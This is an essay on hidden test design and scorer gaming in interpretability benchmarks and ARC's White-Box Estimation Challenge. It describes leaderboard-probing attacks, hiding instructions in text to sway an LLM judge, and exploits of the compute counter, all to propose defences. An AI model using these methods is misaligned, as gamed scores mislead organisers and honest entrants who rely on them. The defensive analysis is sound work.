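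Language models pose a further difficulty because their accuracy depends on what people write as well as on the weights. Wu and colleagues list inputs without a known formula as an open problem. ARC suggests using a second network to turn random numbers into realistic inputs, so that the two networks together form a purely mathematical object. The estimate would then apply to the generated text, and checking whether it also holds for real text would still require samples of real text.

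## What should be hidden, and how does a hidden test wear out?

Authors can adjust a circuit, a description or an estimator until it does well on the cases they can see. A hidden test measures how much of that success carries over to cases they could not use. Organisers can hide more than the inputs, and their choice determines which mistakes the test can catch:

| What the organisers hide | What the test can detect |
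|---|---|
| Inputs | An explanation fitted to particular names, numbers or texts |
| Input pairs for interventions | An explanation that passes only because of how the organisers paired the public inputs |
| Intervention sites | An account fitted to one place in the network that is wrong about the rest |
| Whole tasks, or variants of a task | An explanation of one sentence pattern instead of the behaviour |
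| Whole networks | A procedure that works only on the networks its author practised on |
| The scoring rule | An explanation fitted to one ablation or one measure |

Some of these options suit only certain submissions. A circuit names parts of one network, so nobody can test it on another. Hidden networks suit general procedures, such as the estimators in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Hidden sites suit accounts of a whole computation. If the adding network stores $a+b$ at one site, $c$ must reach the output by another route. A scorer could find that route, take $c$ from the source input $(4,6,8)$, put it into a run on $(1,2,3)$, and expect a total of $1+2+8=11$. But an author who has only located $a+b$ has made no claim about $c$'s route, so the scorer could not fairly deduct marks for leaving it out.

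### Pairs that separate rival explanations

Suppose that every public swap in the adding network uses inputs like $(1,2,1)$ as the base and $(4,5,4)$ as the source. If the site stores $a+b$, the total after the swap is $4+5+1=10$. If it stores $b+c$, the total is $1+5+4=10$. The totals match because $a-c$ is the same in both inputs. An author could claim the wrong sum and still score 100% on the public cases. A hidden set of the same design would also give 100%, however large it was. The hidden set needs pairs in which $a-c$ differs between the base and the source. Most random pairs meet this condition, and the two explanations agree on only 6.7% of them. The chance that three random pairs all fail to separate the explanations is about 0.03%.

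A single well-chosen pair can also rule out $a+c$ and $a+b+c$. All three numbers must change between base and source, each by a different amount. With $(1,2,3)$ as the base and $(4,6,8)$ as the source, the four explanations predict totals of 13 for $a+b$, 15 for $b+c$, 14 for $a+c$ and 18 for $a+b+c$.

The same problem arises with language models. Mueller and colleagues warn that obvious ways of sampling pairs can leave out crucial settings. In their multiple-choice task, one variable is the position of the right answer and another is its letter. Suppose the right answer is D, the fourth option, in the base question and B, the second option, in the source question. Copying the position from the source to the base makes the model choose the base question's second letter, which is B. Copying the letter also gives B. To tell the two variables apart, the organisers also change the letters in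 some pairs. If the source question's options are K, L, M and N, copying the position still gives B, but copying the letter gives L.

The test should include some pairs where the swap shouldn't change the answer. In the RAVEL task, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the scorer swaps, such as a city's country, and half ask about another attribute, which should stay the same. Someone who swaps the whole activation vector fails on the second half, because that changes everything about the city. The test also needs pairs where the answer should change, to catch coordinates that have no effect. For example, swapping the carry from 11 + 71 into 17 + 75 should change the answer from 92 to 82. If the additions are chosen at random, the carry is the same in both inputs about half the time, and coordinates that have no effect would be right in all those cases.

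### New versions of the same task

Circuits often fail on new versions of their own task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter. One variant of the Mary-and-John task has three people instead of two. They searched for a circuit on 600 prompts from each variant and tested it on 200 prompts from another. They counted a failure when the circuit did worse than the second variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain.

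Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list of objects and boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that object but 0.27 on the eighth.

Testing on more sentences of the original kind would not have revealed these failures. But a failure on a new variant doesn't prove that the circuit was wrong for the original kind, because the model may handle the two differently. Authors should therefore state which inputs their explanation covers, and organisers should choose hidden variants within that range.

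A circuit can also score well on varied inputs without being a single mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition that scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the task with objects and boxes, and a circuit for the boxes that scored 0.60 on the boxes and 0.12 on addition. When they searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of both tasks, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Only 2% of its connections were in neither separate circuit, so it was probably two mechanisms combined. Scoring it on hidden tests for each task separately would not reveal this, because both scores would look good. Rai and colleagues could see the merger only by searching on each task alone.

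Some tools now include tests of this kind. *CircuitKIT* checks whether a circuit still works on a related task without a new search, and separately whether a fresh sample of data leads to the same circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tests image-recognition circuits on shifted data. It measures accuracy, though, and on ordinary photographs its circuits reached 95% while the full network reached 78%. A circuit that is right where the network is wrong does not explain the network's mistakes, so a hidden test on new inputs should measure whether the circuit and the network give the same answer.

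### Should the scoring rule be secret?

One reason to hide which ablation the scorer will use is that authors may fit their circuit to it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, for example, found that each circuit-finding method does best on the measure that matches its training.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how much the choice of ablation matters. They created many circuits of equal size by swapping some components of known circuits for others. They judged each circuit's behaviour on 100 held-out prompts, taking the replacement activations from other prompts. They counted how often a faithfulness score, calculated on a different 100 prompts, ranked the worse of two circuits higher.

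One of the circuits completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. When the faithfulness score also used activations from other prompts, it misranked 4.4% of the pairs. With zeros instead, it misranked 53.4%, which is no better than chance. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit ranked higher behaved worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. But when Geng and colleagues compared the published Mary-and-John circuit with altered versions of it, zeros misranked only 3.9% of the pairs, while average activations misranked 33.9%.

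These results show that two common ablation rules can produce unrelated rankings of the same circuits. They do not prove that the ranking from zero ablation is the wrong one, because Geng and colleagues' own standard for the better circuit uses activations from other prompts. If organisers kept the rule secret, the winner would depend largely on which rule they happened to pick, and authors would not know what question they were supposed to answer with their circuit. It would be fairer to announce several ablations, score every entry under each, and hide only the test cases.

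### Average and worst-case scores

Most scorers average over the hidden cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that an average can mask failures on individual inputs. To look for such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, ran three published circuits on 1,000 inputs each. They combined every input with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, which made a million cases per circuit. In each case they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's predictions and the circuit's:

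$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_y M(y)\,\log\frac{M(y)}{C(y)}$$

Here $M(y)$ and $C(y)$ are the probabilities that the network and the circuit give to the next token $y$. The divergence is 0 if these probabilities are identical for every token. If the network gave one token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of 0.7%.

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Largest |
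|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Code documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the Mary-and-John circuit often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. Their data contained only eight objects, so others could be worse. In seven of the ten worst cases for the code documentation circuit, the replacement activations came from the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original code did not contain it. The circuit for later years did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the network's.

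This test was harsher than the original ones. Earlier researchers had paired each Mary-and-John sentence with one that differed only in the names, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the place and the object differ. This looser pairing probably doesn't explain the pattern of romantic objects, which was even clearer in earlier runs that used one fixed replacement input.

Worst-case tests need many cases. The chance that $n$ random cases include at least one of the worst 1% is $1-0.99^n$, which is about 40% for 50 cases and almost 100% for 1,000. Estimating an upper limit on how bad the failures are takes more care. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 independent cases, the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper limit for the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. A similar limit for the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, takes 31,236 cases.

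A result on one input can also mislead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a poor circuit may agree with the network on one input by coincidence. Adding connections may then make the circuit worse on that input while making it better overall.

The faithfulness ratio from MIB is particularly unsuitable for single inputs. Suppose the full network scores 1.1 on one input, the empty circuit scores 1.0 and a submitted circuit scores 1.5. The submitted circuit is off by only 0.4, but its faithfulness is $0.5/0.1=5$. A worst-case score should use a direct difference between outputs, such as the KL divergence. A high percentile is also better than the single worst case, which can depend on one unusual input.

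### How much luck a small hidden set allows

Suppose that an explanation would be right on 80% of all possible cases. Its score on $n$ random hidden cases will vary around 80% with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p=0.8$. The table applies this to the sizes that Arad and colleagues give for MIB's hidden sets. All errors are in percentage points.

| Task | Hidden cases | Standard error | Average excess of the best of 100 |
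|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of objects | 50 | 5.7 | 14 |
| Challenging science questions | 586 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Mary and John, addition, subtraction | 1,000 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Easy science questions | 1,188 | 1.2 | 3 |

The last column shows what happens when organisers pick a winner. If 100 entries are all right on 80% of possible cases and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high. With 50 cases, the winner would appear to be right about 94% of the time. (An exact calculation gives 93%, because the usual approximation is slightly off for so few cases.)

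Real entries face the same hidden cases and often fail on the same ones, so their scores rise and fall together and the winner's advantage is smaller. For the same reason, organisers should compare two entries case by case. Suppose one entry is right on five of 50 cases where its rival is wrong, and wrong on one where its rival is right. It leads by eight points, but only six cases distinguish the two. If the entries were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time.

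Even large hidden sets may not separate the best entries. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They used 8,400 hidden cases to compare the leader on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine entries. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two of the nine differed significantly from the leader.

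Organisers may also have fewer useful cases than they started with. For the variable track, Mueller and colleagues remove every case in which the model gets either the base question or the counterfactual one wrong. If a model is right 92% of the time, at most about 46 of 50 cases would remain, and none of them would test an explanation of the model's mistakes. Similarity between cases also matters, because a thousand sentences built from a few templates and eight objects provide much less evidence than a thousand independent sentences.

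### How repeated scoring reveals hidden answers

These calculations assume that nobody has used the hidden scores to improve an entry. If a hidden test has 50 yes-or-no questions and entrants learn their exact score after each submission, an entrant can change one answer, resubmit, and see whether the change was right. Repeating this for each question reveals all the correct answers in at most 51 submissions.

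Blum and Hardt describe an attack that gains an advantage much sooner:

1. The entrant submits $k$ random lists of answers.
2. The entrant keeps those that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, the entrant gives the answer that appears on most of the kept lists.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$. By a rough calculation, 100 random lists would reach 57% on a test with 1,000 questions and 79% on a test with 50. On new questions, the entrant would still be right half the time.

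Explanations are harder to attack because an entrant who submits a circuit cannot set the answer to each case separately. But the same approach could work if an entrant submitted slightly altered circuits, kept those that scored higher and averaged their importance scores. People may do something similar without meaning to cheat, by keeping every change that raised their score.

The feedback does more damage than the number of entries. If the entrants fix all $k$ entries before anyone sees a score, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any score is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

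$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 1,000 hidden cases and 100 entries, there is a 95% probability that all the scores are within 6.4 percentage points of their true values. With 10,000 entries, the limit rises only to 8.0 points. These limits no longer apply once entrants choose new entries in response to earlier scores.

### Slowing the leak

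Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives an entrant a new score only if it beats the previous best by some margin $\eta$. If $a_t$ is the entry's actual score on the hidden cases, the leaderboard displays

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t \text{ rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } a_t > A_{t-1} + \eta \\ A_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the margin is one point and the previous best is 80%, the leaderboard shows 80% again for an entry that scores 80.6%, and 82% for one that scores 82.3%. The displayed score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times in total, where $\eta$ is the margin, so most submissions reveal almost nothing. In theory, the error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

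In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the ordinary leaderboard soon showed scores that were far too high, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true values. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recalculate the photo contest's leaderboard from 1,785 real submissions. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, so the protection did very little harm to honest entrants.

At the sizes MIB uses, the theorem's guarantee is much weaker than these results. For 100 submissions and 1,000 hidden cases, it allows an error of about 33 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. The simulation is therefore a better reason than the theorem to use the Ladder.

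An entrant with several accounts can also get around the Ladder, because each account has its own previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, which doesn't require entrants to be honest about their accounts.

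The reusable holdout, by Dwork and colleagues, compares each entry's public and hidden scores. The entrant sees only the public score if the two roughly agree, and otherwise sees the hidden score with random noise added. This method assumes that both sets contain the same kind of case, but in MIB's Mary-and-John task the hidden set has new names and objects. Even an honest entry's scores might differ there, and the scorer would keep revealing hidden scores, so organisers who hide unfamiliar cases lose some of the method's protection.

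Dwork and colleagues, whose earlier work on the same problem inspired the Ladder, tried to give an accurate answer to every question an analyst might ask. Blum and Hardt cite later proofs that no efficient method can do this for many more than about $n^2$ questions, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard. The Ladder avoids this limit because it guarantees an accurate figure only for the best entry so far.

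Organisers more often use simple restrictions. The BlackboxNLP contest allowed two submissions a week, or about 26 over three months. Rounding the scores gives limited protection, because Blum and Hardt prove that their attack still works if scores are off by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 cases.

Fresh test cases solve the problem most completely, but they aren't available for every task. Anyone can generate new questions about the colours of objects. For addition, however, Mueller and colleagues used every pair of one- and two-digit numbers, and the science questions come from a fixed public collection. For tasks like the last two, organisers can keep one set of cases for a single final ranking and use a different set for any scores they release beforehand.

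### Overfitting in Kaggle contests

Kaggle works this way. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and their scores on the other part decide the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) used the difference between the two scores to measure overfitting in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, and found surprisingly little.

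In all but one of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the public and final scores rose together and stayed close. In the exception, the organisers had not split their data randomly. Among the top 10% of submissions, two more contests had substantial differences between the two scores. One drew its roughly 4,000 test cases from only seven people, and the other had a public test set of just 90 cases. In the four largest contests, the top submissions' public and final scores differed by at most about one percentage point, and in one of these the final scores were higher. Many differences were still larger than chance alone would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it seldom mattered.

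This is good news for contests with large test sets, since the public test sets in those four contests contained between 3,171 and 530,455 cases. MIB's set of 50 cases is closer in size to the set of 90 where Roelofs and colleagues did find a problem.

A study of human contestants also can't settle what AI agents would do. Blum and Hardt suggest that people may overfit so little because they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry is clearly better than their last, which is in effect the Ladder's rule. An agent could instead exploit every small change in the score, and it could submit far more often. Haklay and colleagues' agent already made thousands of tool calls, so submitting that many entries would not be very difficult.

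A limit per team is also less effective if one person can run many agents under different accounts. No published work appears to have repeated the Kaggle study with AI entrants. Until someone does, organisers with only 50 hidden cases would be wise to release no scores on them before the final ranking.

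## How is a scorer gamed, and what prevents it?

Hidden test cases stop entrants from fitting an explanation to those cases. A submission can still get every case right without explaining anything, and hiding the cases does not protect the scoring program.

### Copies, tables and persuasive texts

If a scorer accepts any program as an explanation and compares its predictions with the network's outputs, an entrant could submit all the network's weights with code to run them. This copy would be right on every hidden input and every interchange intervention, because each part of it corresponds to the same part of the original. By the definition of causal abstraction, every network is a perfect abstraction of itself.

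A size limit, such as a tenth as many numbers as the network has weights, prevents an entrant from submitting a copy of the network. The entrant might then train a smaller network to imitate the original's outputs, and it could do well on ordinary hidden inputs. But its parts need not correspond to anything in the original, so interventions should reveal the mismatch. Interventions only work as a check if the scorer also restricts the map between the two networks, since an unrestricted map can fit almost any algorithm to any network.

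Tables of answers need a similar limit. The adding network has only 1,000 possible inputs, so an entrant could list every total, and the table would cover all the hidden inputs. Predicting swaps at one site would take a table of a million pairs of inputs, which a size limit would easily rule out. When there are too many possible inputs to list, an entrant can store answers only for the public cases, and fresh hidden cases are enough to catch that.

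A written explanation can also score well without explaining much, because an LLM judge may reward agreeable or vague text. For example, if a site stores $a+b$, the text "this site stores the sum of two neighbouring numbers" contains nothing false but doesn't say which numbers. A judge with the answer key might still give it most of the marks. A text could also include instructions telling the judge to award a high score.

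As with neuron labels, the best defence is to ask the model for a prediction instead of a mark. Suppose the scorer swaps the site's value from the source input $(4,6,8)$ into the base input $(1,2,3)$. The total should be 13 if the site stores $a+b$ and 15 if it stores $b+c$. A reader with only the vague text can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half. Under the logarithmic score that Xie and colleagues use for scientific hypotheses, the penalty for this is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while a text that clearly says $a+b$ gets almost no penalty. Adding flattery to the vague text doesn't reduce its penalty, because flattery doesn't help the reader predict the total.

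The same score discourages authors from sounding more confident than they are. An author who is 80% sure of $a+b$ can expect a loss of 0.50 if the text makes the reader 80% sure, but 0.93 if it makes the reader 99% sure. Authors also gain less from tailoring their wording to one reader model if organisers use a different one for the final ranking.

### Interventions through an unused route

An entrant who searches for a variable's location can pass without any of these tricks, and possibly without knowing that anything is wrong. The search is trained with a reward for any swap that changes the output in the right way, so it may find one that works through a route the network doesn't normally use.

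For example, suppose one site in the adding network holds two activations. The first is always $a+b$, but the later layers don't use it because the network computes its total elsewhere. The second is 0 on every input, but if someone replaces it with another number, the later layers add twice that number to the total. The site therefore doesn't affect ordinary addition.

An entrant claims that $a+b$ lies along the diagonal between the two activations, in the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. To test this, the scorer changes the base activations $h_b$ only along $v$, using the source activations $h_s$:

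$$h^{*} = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

With $(1,2,3)$ as the base and $(4,6,8)$ as the source, the site holds $(3,0)$ and $(10,0)$. The possible swaps give:

| What the scorer swaps | Activations afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | $(10,\,0)$ | 6 |
| Second activation | $(3,\,0)$ | 6 |
| Both activations | $(10,\,0)$ | 6 |
| The diagonal direction | $(6.5,\,3.5)$ | 13 |

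The diagonal swap gives exactly the total that the explanation predicts for every pair of inputs, because the total always changes by the difference in $a+b$. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%, and no hidden input would lower it. Restricting entrants to rotations doesn't help, because rotating the original coordinates can produce the diagonal direction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). They call the first activation causally disconnected and the second dormant. A trained direction can combine the two, so that the first supplies the information and the second affects the output. They reported such a case in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John, and argued that the problem is likely to occur in practice.

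As the table suggests, a simple defence is to swap the whole activation vector as well. If a small part of the vector has a large effect but the whole has none, the explanation is suspect. The scorer can also remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeat the test. In the example, this leaves only the second activation, which is 0 in both inputs, so the effect disappears. The scorer could also use ablation, since replacing both activations with their averages would leave every total unchanged.

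In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. A test based on that definition can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

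The objection is a good reason not to reject a direction just because later layers ignore part of it, since this is probably true of most directions in a large network. But it doesn't justify the claim about the adding network, where the site has no effect on any ordinary run. A scorer should therefore publish the results of the additional tests beside the main score, and organisers should examine entries whose effect disappears in those tests. The whole-vector comparison is harder to interpret in a real network than in this example, because swapping the whole vector also changes other variables.

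### The task in the White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's 2026 contest provides a detailed public record of what happens when many people try to get the best score from one scorer. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of an MLP and estimates the average activation of each neuron over random inputs. The weights are random too, and each number in an input comes from a standard normal distribution. For neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$, the quantity to estimate is

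$$Y_{\ell,i} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[h^{(\ell)}_i(x)\big]$$

Programs return estimates for every layer, but only the last layer counts towards the ranking. AIcrowd's reference values come from about a billion sampled runs per network.

Each program has a budget of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. Counting operations instead of time should make faster hardware irrelevant. The organisers changed the networks between rounds:

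| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network (FLOPs) | $6.8\times10^{10}$ | $2.72\times10^{11}$ | $2.2\times10^{12}$ |

One run of a network takes about two operations per weight, so the budget in each of the three rounds allows about 65,000 runs. This is consistent with AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), which says that entrants get about 15,000 times less computation than the reference estimate used.

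The score for one network, according to AIcrowd's *Scoring Model*, is

$$s = \mathrm{MSE}\times\max\left(0.1,\ \frac{C}{B}\right), \qquad C = F + \lambda R$$

Here MSE is the average squared error over the last layer, $B$ is the budget and $F$ is the number of counted operations. $R$ is the time in seconds that the program spends outside the counter, and $\lambda = 10^{11}$ converts seconds into operations. Lower scores are better. A program that exceeds the budget on a network is scored as if it had predicted all zeros for that network, with no discount.

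One version of AIcrowd's challenge page gives a minimum of 0.5 instead of 0.1, but published scores agree with 0.1. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), lists an entry by mliston with an error of $1.218\times10^{-6}$ that used 10.95% of the budget. Multiplying the two gives its official score, $1.334\times10^{-7}$. A minimum of 0.5 would have given $6.09\times10^{-7}$. Another entry, by andrei_bulzan, was about 5.5 times more accurate but used 52% of the budget, so its score of $1.143\times10^{-7}$ was only slightly better.

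The discount has a neat consequence for an entrant who only samples. If a single run has variance $V$ and costs $c$, then $n$ runs have an error of $V/n$ and cost $cn$. As long as the cost is between 10% and 100% of the budget, the score is

$$\frac{V}{n}\times\frac{cn}{B} = \frac{Vc}{B}$$

so taking more samples makes no difference. With the variance of 0.0405 that one participant measured in Phase 1, the formula gives $6.2\times10^{-7}$. The grader's own sampling comparison gave $6.47\times10^{-7}$.

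In *A bet on a floor, filed before the reveal*, a thread on the contest forum, the organisers accept the formula for pure sampling but reject a much lower score as evidence of cheating. An analytic method takes no samples, so the formula doesn't apply to it. A hybrid uses a fixed amount of compute for its analytic part as well as some for each sample, so the number of samples no longer cancels out. Beating the formula is the purpose of the contest, and the organisers have to look at how a program got its score before they can call it cheating.

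### Entries that recognised the test networks

In Phase 1, AIcrowd ran every submission on 50 public and 50 private networks. A program can recognise the public networks, but it cannot contain the answers for networks that nobody has generated yet. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the participant marius_binner described an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. This would be very unlikely if the program treated both groups the same way.

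AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) confirms that some submissions clearly overfitted to the public networks, including their names and identifiers. The organisers allowed this, but it doesn't help anyone win a prize, because the final ranking uses only new networks. Each team may choose up to two entries for the final run. The organisers choose the number of new networks to separate entries with similar scores, and they generate more if two entries are still statistically close.

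This is a better defence than a ban, because organisers don't need to prove what an entrant intended. It works because random networks take little compute to generate.

The private networks also help detect gaming before the final run, since a large gap between an entry's public and private scores suggests that its program treats the public cases specially.

### Faults in the computation counter

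The budget depends on flopscope, a software library that counts operations. At the launch, the Alignment Research Center warned that the counter was "definitely hackable" in ways that anyone would recognise as hacking once someone pointed them out. The Center made contestants responsible for ensuring that their programs, including those written by LLMs, did not hack the counter.

Deliberate tampering turned out to be only part of the problem. Entrants could also benefit from ordinary calculations that the counter priced wrongly:

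| Kind of fault | Why it mattered | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Some random-number calls went uncounted | Sampling could use computation for free | Count them |
| A batch of problems cost as much as one | The price could be many times too low | Charge for the whole batch |
| High- and low-precision numbers cost the same | Two numbers could travel in the space of one | Charge double for 64-bit arithmetic |
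| Moving data was free | Entrants could replace calculations with large tables | Charge for each item moved |
| Uncounted code ran on many processor cores | Its time cost only as much as one core's | Allow one core |

AIcrowd's *Changelog* describes the first fault, and a participant, williawa, reported the second in *There is a bug in flopscope.numpy.linalg.solve that undercounts batched right-hand sides*. The report demonstrated a case in which flopscope gave the same count for forty times as much arithmetic. Williawa also wrote that the leading entry at the time used the fault, and asked whether anyone could withdraw that entry. The organisers replied that withdrawal was impossible, but that they would rescore the affected submissions after fixing the fault.

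Until then, the leaderboard was hard to interpret. Another participant in the thread could not tell whether a score of $1.5\times10^{-7}$ fell outside the real top 20 or was the best honest score in the contest. Undercounting also harmed people who had not used it, because they could not judge which methods were worth pursuing.

AIcrowd had the programs as well as their predictions, so when it changed the prices, it rescored old entries by running the affected programs again under the new rules. Participants found many of the faults, and the organisers offered prizes of \$500 to \$5,000 for useful reports and other community contributions. They also promised that finding a pricing fault would not by itself lead to disqualification. Otherwise, someone who found a fault would have had good reason to keep quiet and use it.

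The charge for running time was harder to fix. The rules let programs do some work outside the counter, such as the ordinary Python instructions that connect counted operations. Some entrants did their main calculation there too. *Recommendation*, a post on the contest forum, reports that counted operations made up less than a thousandth of the total charge for top submissions. It also reports that identical files got quite different scores at different times, because running time depended on how busy the grading machines were.

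Restricting such code to one core reduced the advantage. But a participant who replied to AIcrowd's update estimated that a single modern core does 150 to 200 billion operations a second, while each second still counted as only 100 billion. By that estimate, the total still included only about half of the arithmetic that was not counted directly. On some entries, directly counted operations made up only about a hundred-thousandth of the total. AIcrowd checked a random sample of submissions and found that the great majority did not use this loophole.

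Raising the charge per second would have hurt honest entrants too. Andrei_bulzan's program spent only 0.17 seconds per network outside the counter, but that time made up 12% of its total charge. If the charge per second had been ten times higher, the total would have more than doubled, although the program was not doing anything the organisers wanted to discourage.

### Removed entries and stricter rules

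At the end of Phase 1, a final rescoring removed the two entries with the lowest scores ($9.5\times10^{-11}$ and about $1.5\times10^{-9}$). Almost all the other scores stayed the same. One of the two entrants reappeared further down with another entry, at $1.34\times10^{-7}$.

The removed scores had already looked implausible. The participant trim_qewas had estimated that even an analytic method given the true averages, correlations and certain higher-order statistics at every layer would score about $8\times10^{-9}$, several times worse than the weaker of the two removed entries. This limit applies only to such methods, so it does not prove misconduct. jamesrahenry notes that the organisers removed the entries without a technical explanation.

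Another entrant, Mliston, disclosed that their best public entry, at $8.62\times10^{-8}$, relied on a fault that let them take about twice as many samples as were counted against their budget. They called the entry invalid and did not choose it for the final evaluation. A second participant had audited the standard operations and found no undercounting, because the fault appeared only in larger calculations than the audit covered. Such an audit can find faults but cannot show that none remain.

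AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) substantially changed the rules. All computation must now go through the counter. Entrants may use ordinary Python instructions for loops and bookkeeping, but not compiled code, other numerical libraries or parallel processes. Time outside the counter no longer adds to the score, but a program that spends more than 0.4 seconds there gets the zero prediction for that network. *Recommendation* had proposed both a cap on time and a complete switch to counted operations, but as separate options.

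The cap also limits the benefit from undetected cheating. At 150 to 200 billion operations a second, one core could perform roughly 3% to 4% of the full Phase 2 budget in 0.4 seconds. That is a small advantage for a program that uses the whole budget, but for one that uses only a tenth of it, the hidden work would equal about a third of the counted work. The organisers therefore prohibit meaningful computation in that time even if it stays below the cap, and they examine programs with unusual timings.

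Automated checks run on every entry. They can invalidate it or send it to an AI-assisted review, and people decide any remaining cases. This review may continue after an entry appears on the leaderboard, so a high position doesn't mean the organisers have approved the method. Data files are still allowed, but the organisers can disqualify an entry if they think a file is really a program.

AIcrowd also reduced the daily limit from 50 submissions per team to 10. Under the old limit, a team could have made 2,700 submissions between 18 June and 10 August, which would have given it many chances to adapt to just 50 public networks.

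After these changes, participants reported more pricing problems during Phase 2, and the organisers said they would release another version of the counter and rescore affected entries before teams chose their final submissions. Repeated repairs make scores comparable, but entrants have to keep adapting their programs to new prices. One participant also found a discrepancy in the Phase 1 time limit. The published software set a limit of 60 seconds per network, but the public records showed a successful run of 64.8 seconds. That participant's team had already rejected several methods because it expected the program to enforce a 30-second limit on predictions.

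### No final results yet

As of early October 2026, AIcrowd had not announced final results for either phase. The final run for Phase 1 was still in progress when Phase 2 opened, so the available Phase 1 ranking comes from the public networks, which some entrants fitted. Phase 2 accepts submissions until 17 October, and the winners will be announced on 15 November, according to a participant's post.

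After the rescoring, an entry by ednacob led that ranking with a score of $1.845\times10^{-8}$. Its squared error was about five times lower than that of the best published family of methods, and it used about half the budget. jamesrahenry suggests it may contain a valuable new idea, but nobody outside the team had published an explanation of how it works. Surviving the rescoring is some evidence in its favour. A good result on new networks would rule out fitting to the public ones, but a code review would still have to establish that all its computation was counted against the budget.

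### Why sampling did well

ARC expected the best possible programs to be mechanistic, but the rules allowed any method. In the warm-up, with only eight layers, the leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's own cumulant method, combined with small trained networks. In Phase 1, versions of sampling took the lead. AIcrowd confirms that the best-performing methods tended to be versions of sampling, which supports the census's main finding.

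The two types of entry from one team make a useful comparison. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, describe an entry that runs the network on carefully spread-out inputs and then corrects the result with an analytic estimate. The team also submitted a purely mechanistic program. The table includes plain sampling and another program that takes no samples:

| Method | Squared error | Score |
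|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling at full budget | $6.47\times10^{-7}$ | $6.47\times10^{-7}$ |
| Team Puffi, spread-out inputs with corrections | $1.89\times10^{-7}$ | $9.09\times10^{-8}$ |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic | $2.66\times10^{-6}$ | $1.65\times10^{-6}$ |
| keenanpepper, learned rule without samples | $1.50\times10^{-5}$ | $1.95\times10^{-6}$ |

Team Puffi's mechanistic entry scored about 18 times worse than its other entry and 2.6 times worse than plain sampling. The better entry is a hybrid, so calling it "sampling" is slightly misleading. It still has to run the network many times, but it chooses most of its inputs by a mathematical rule instead of at random and uses the weights to correct the result.

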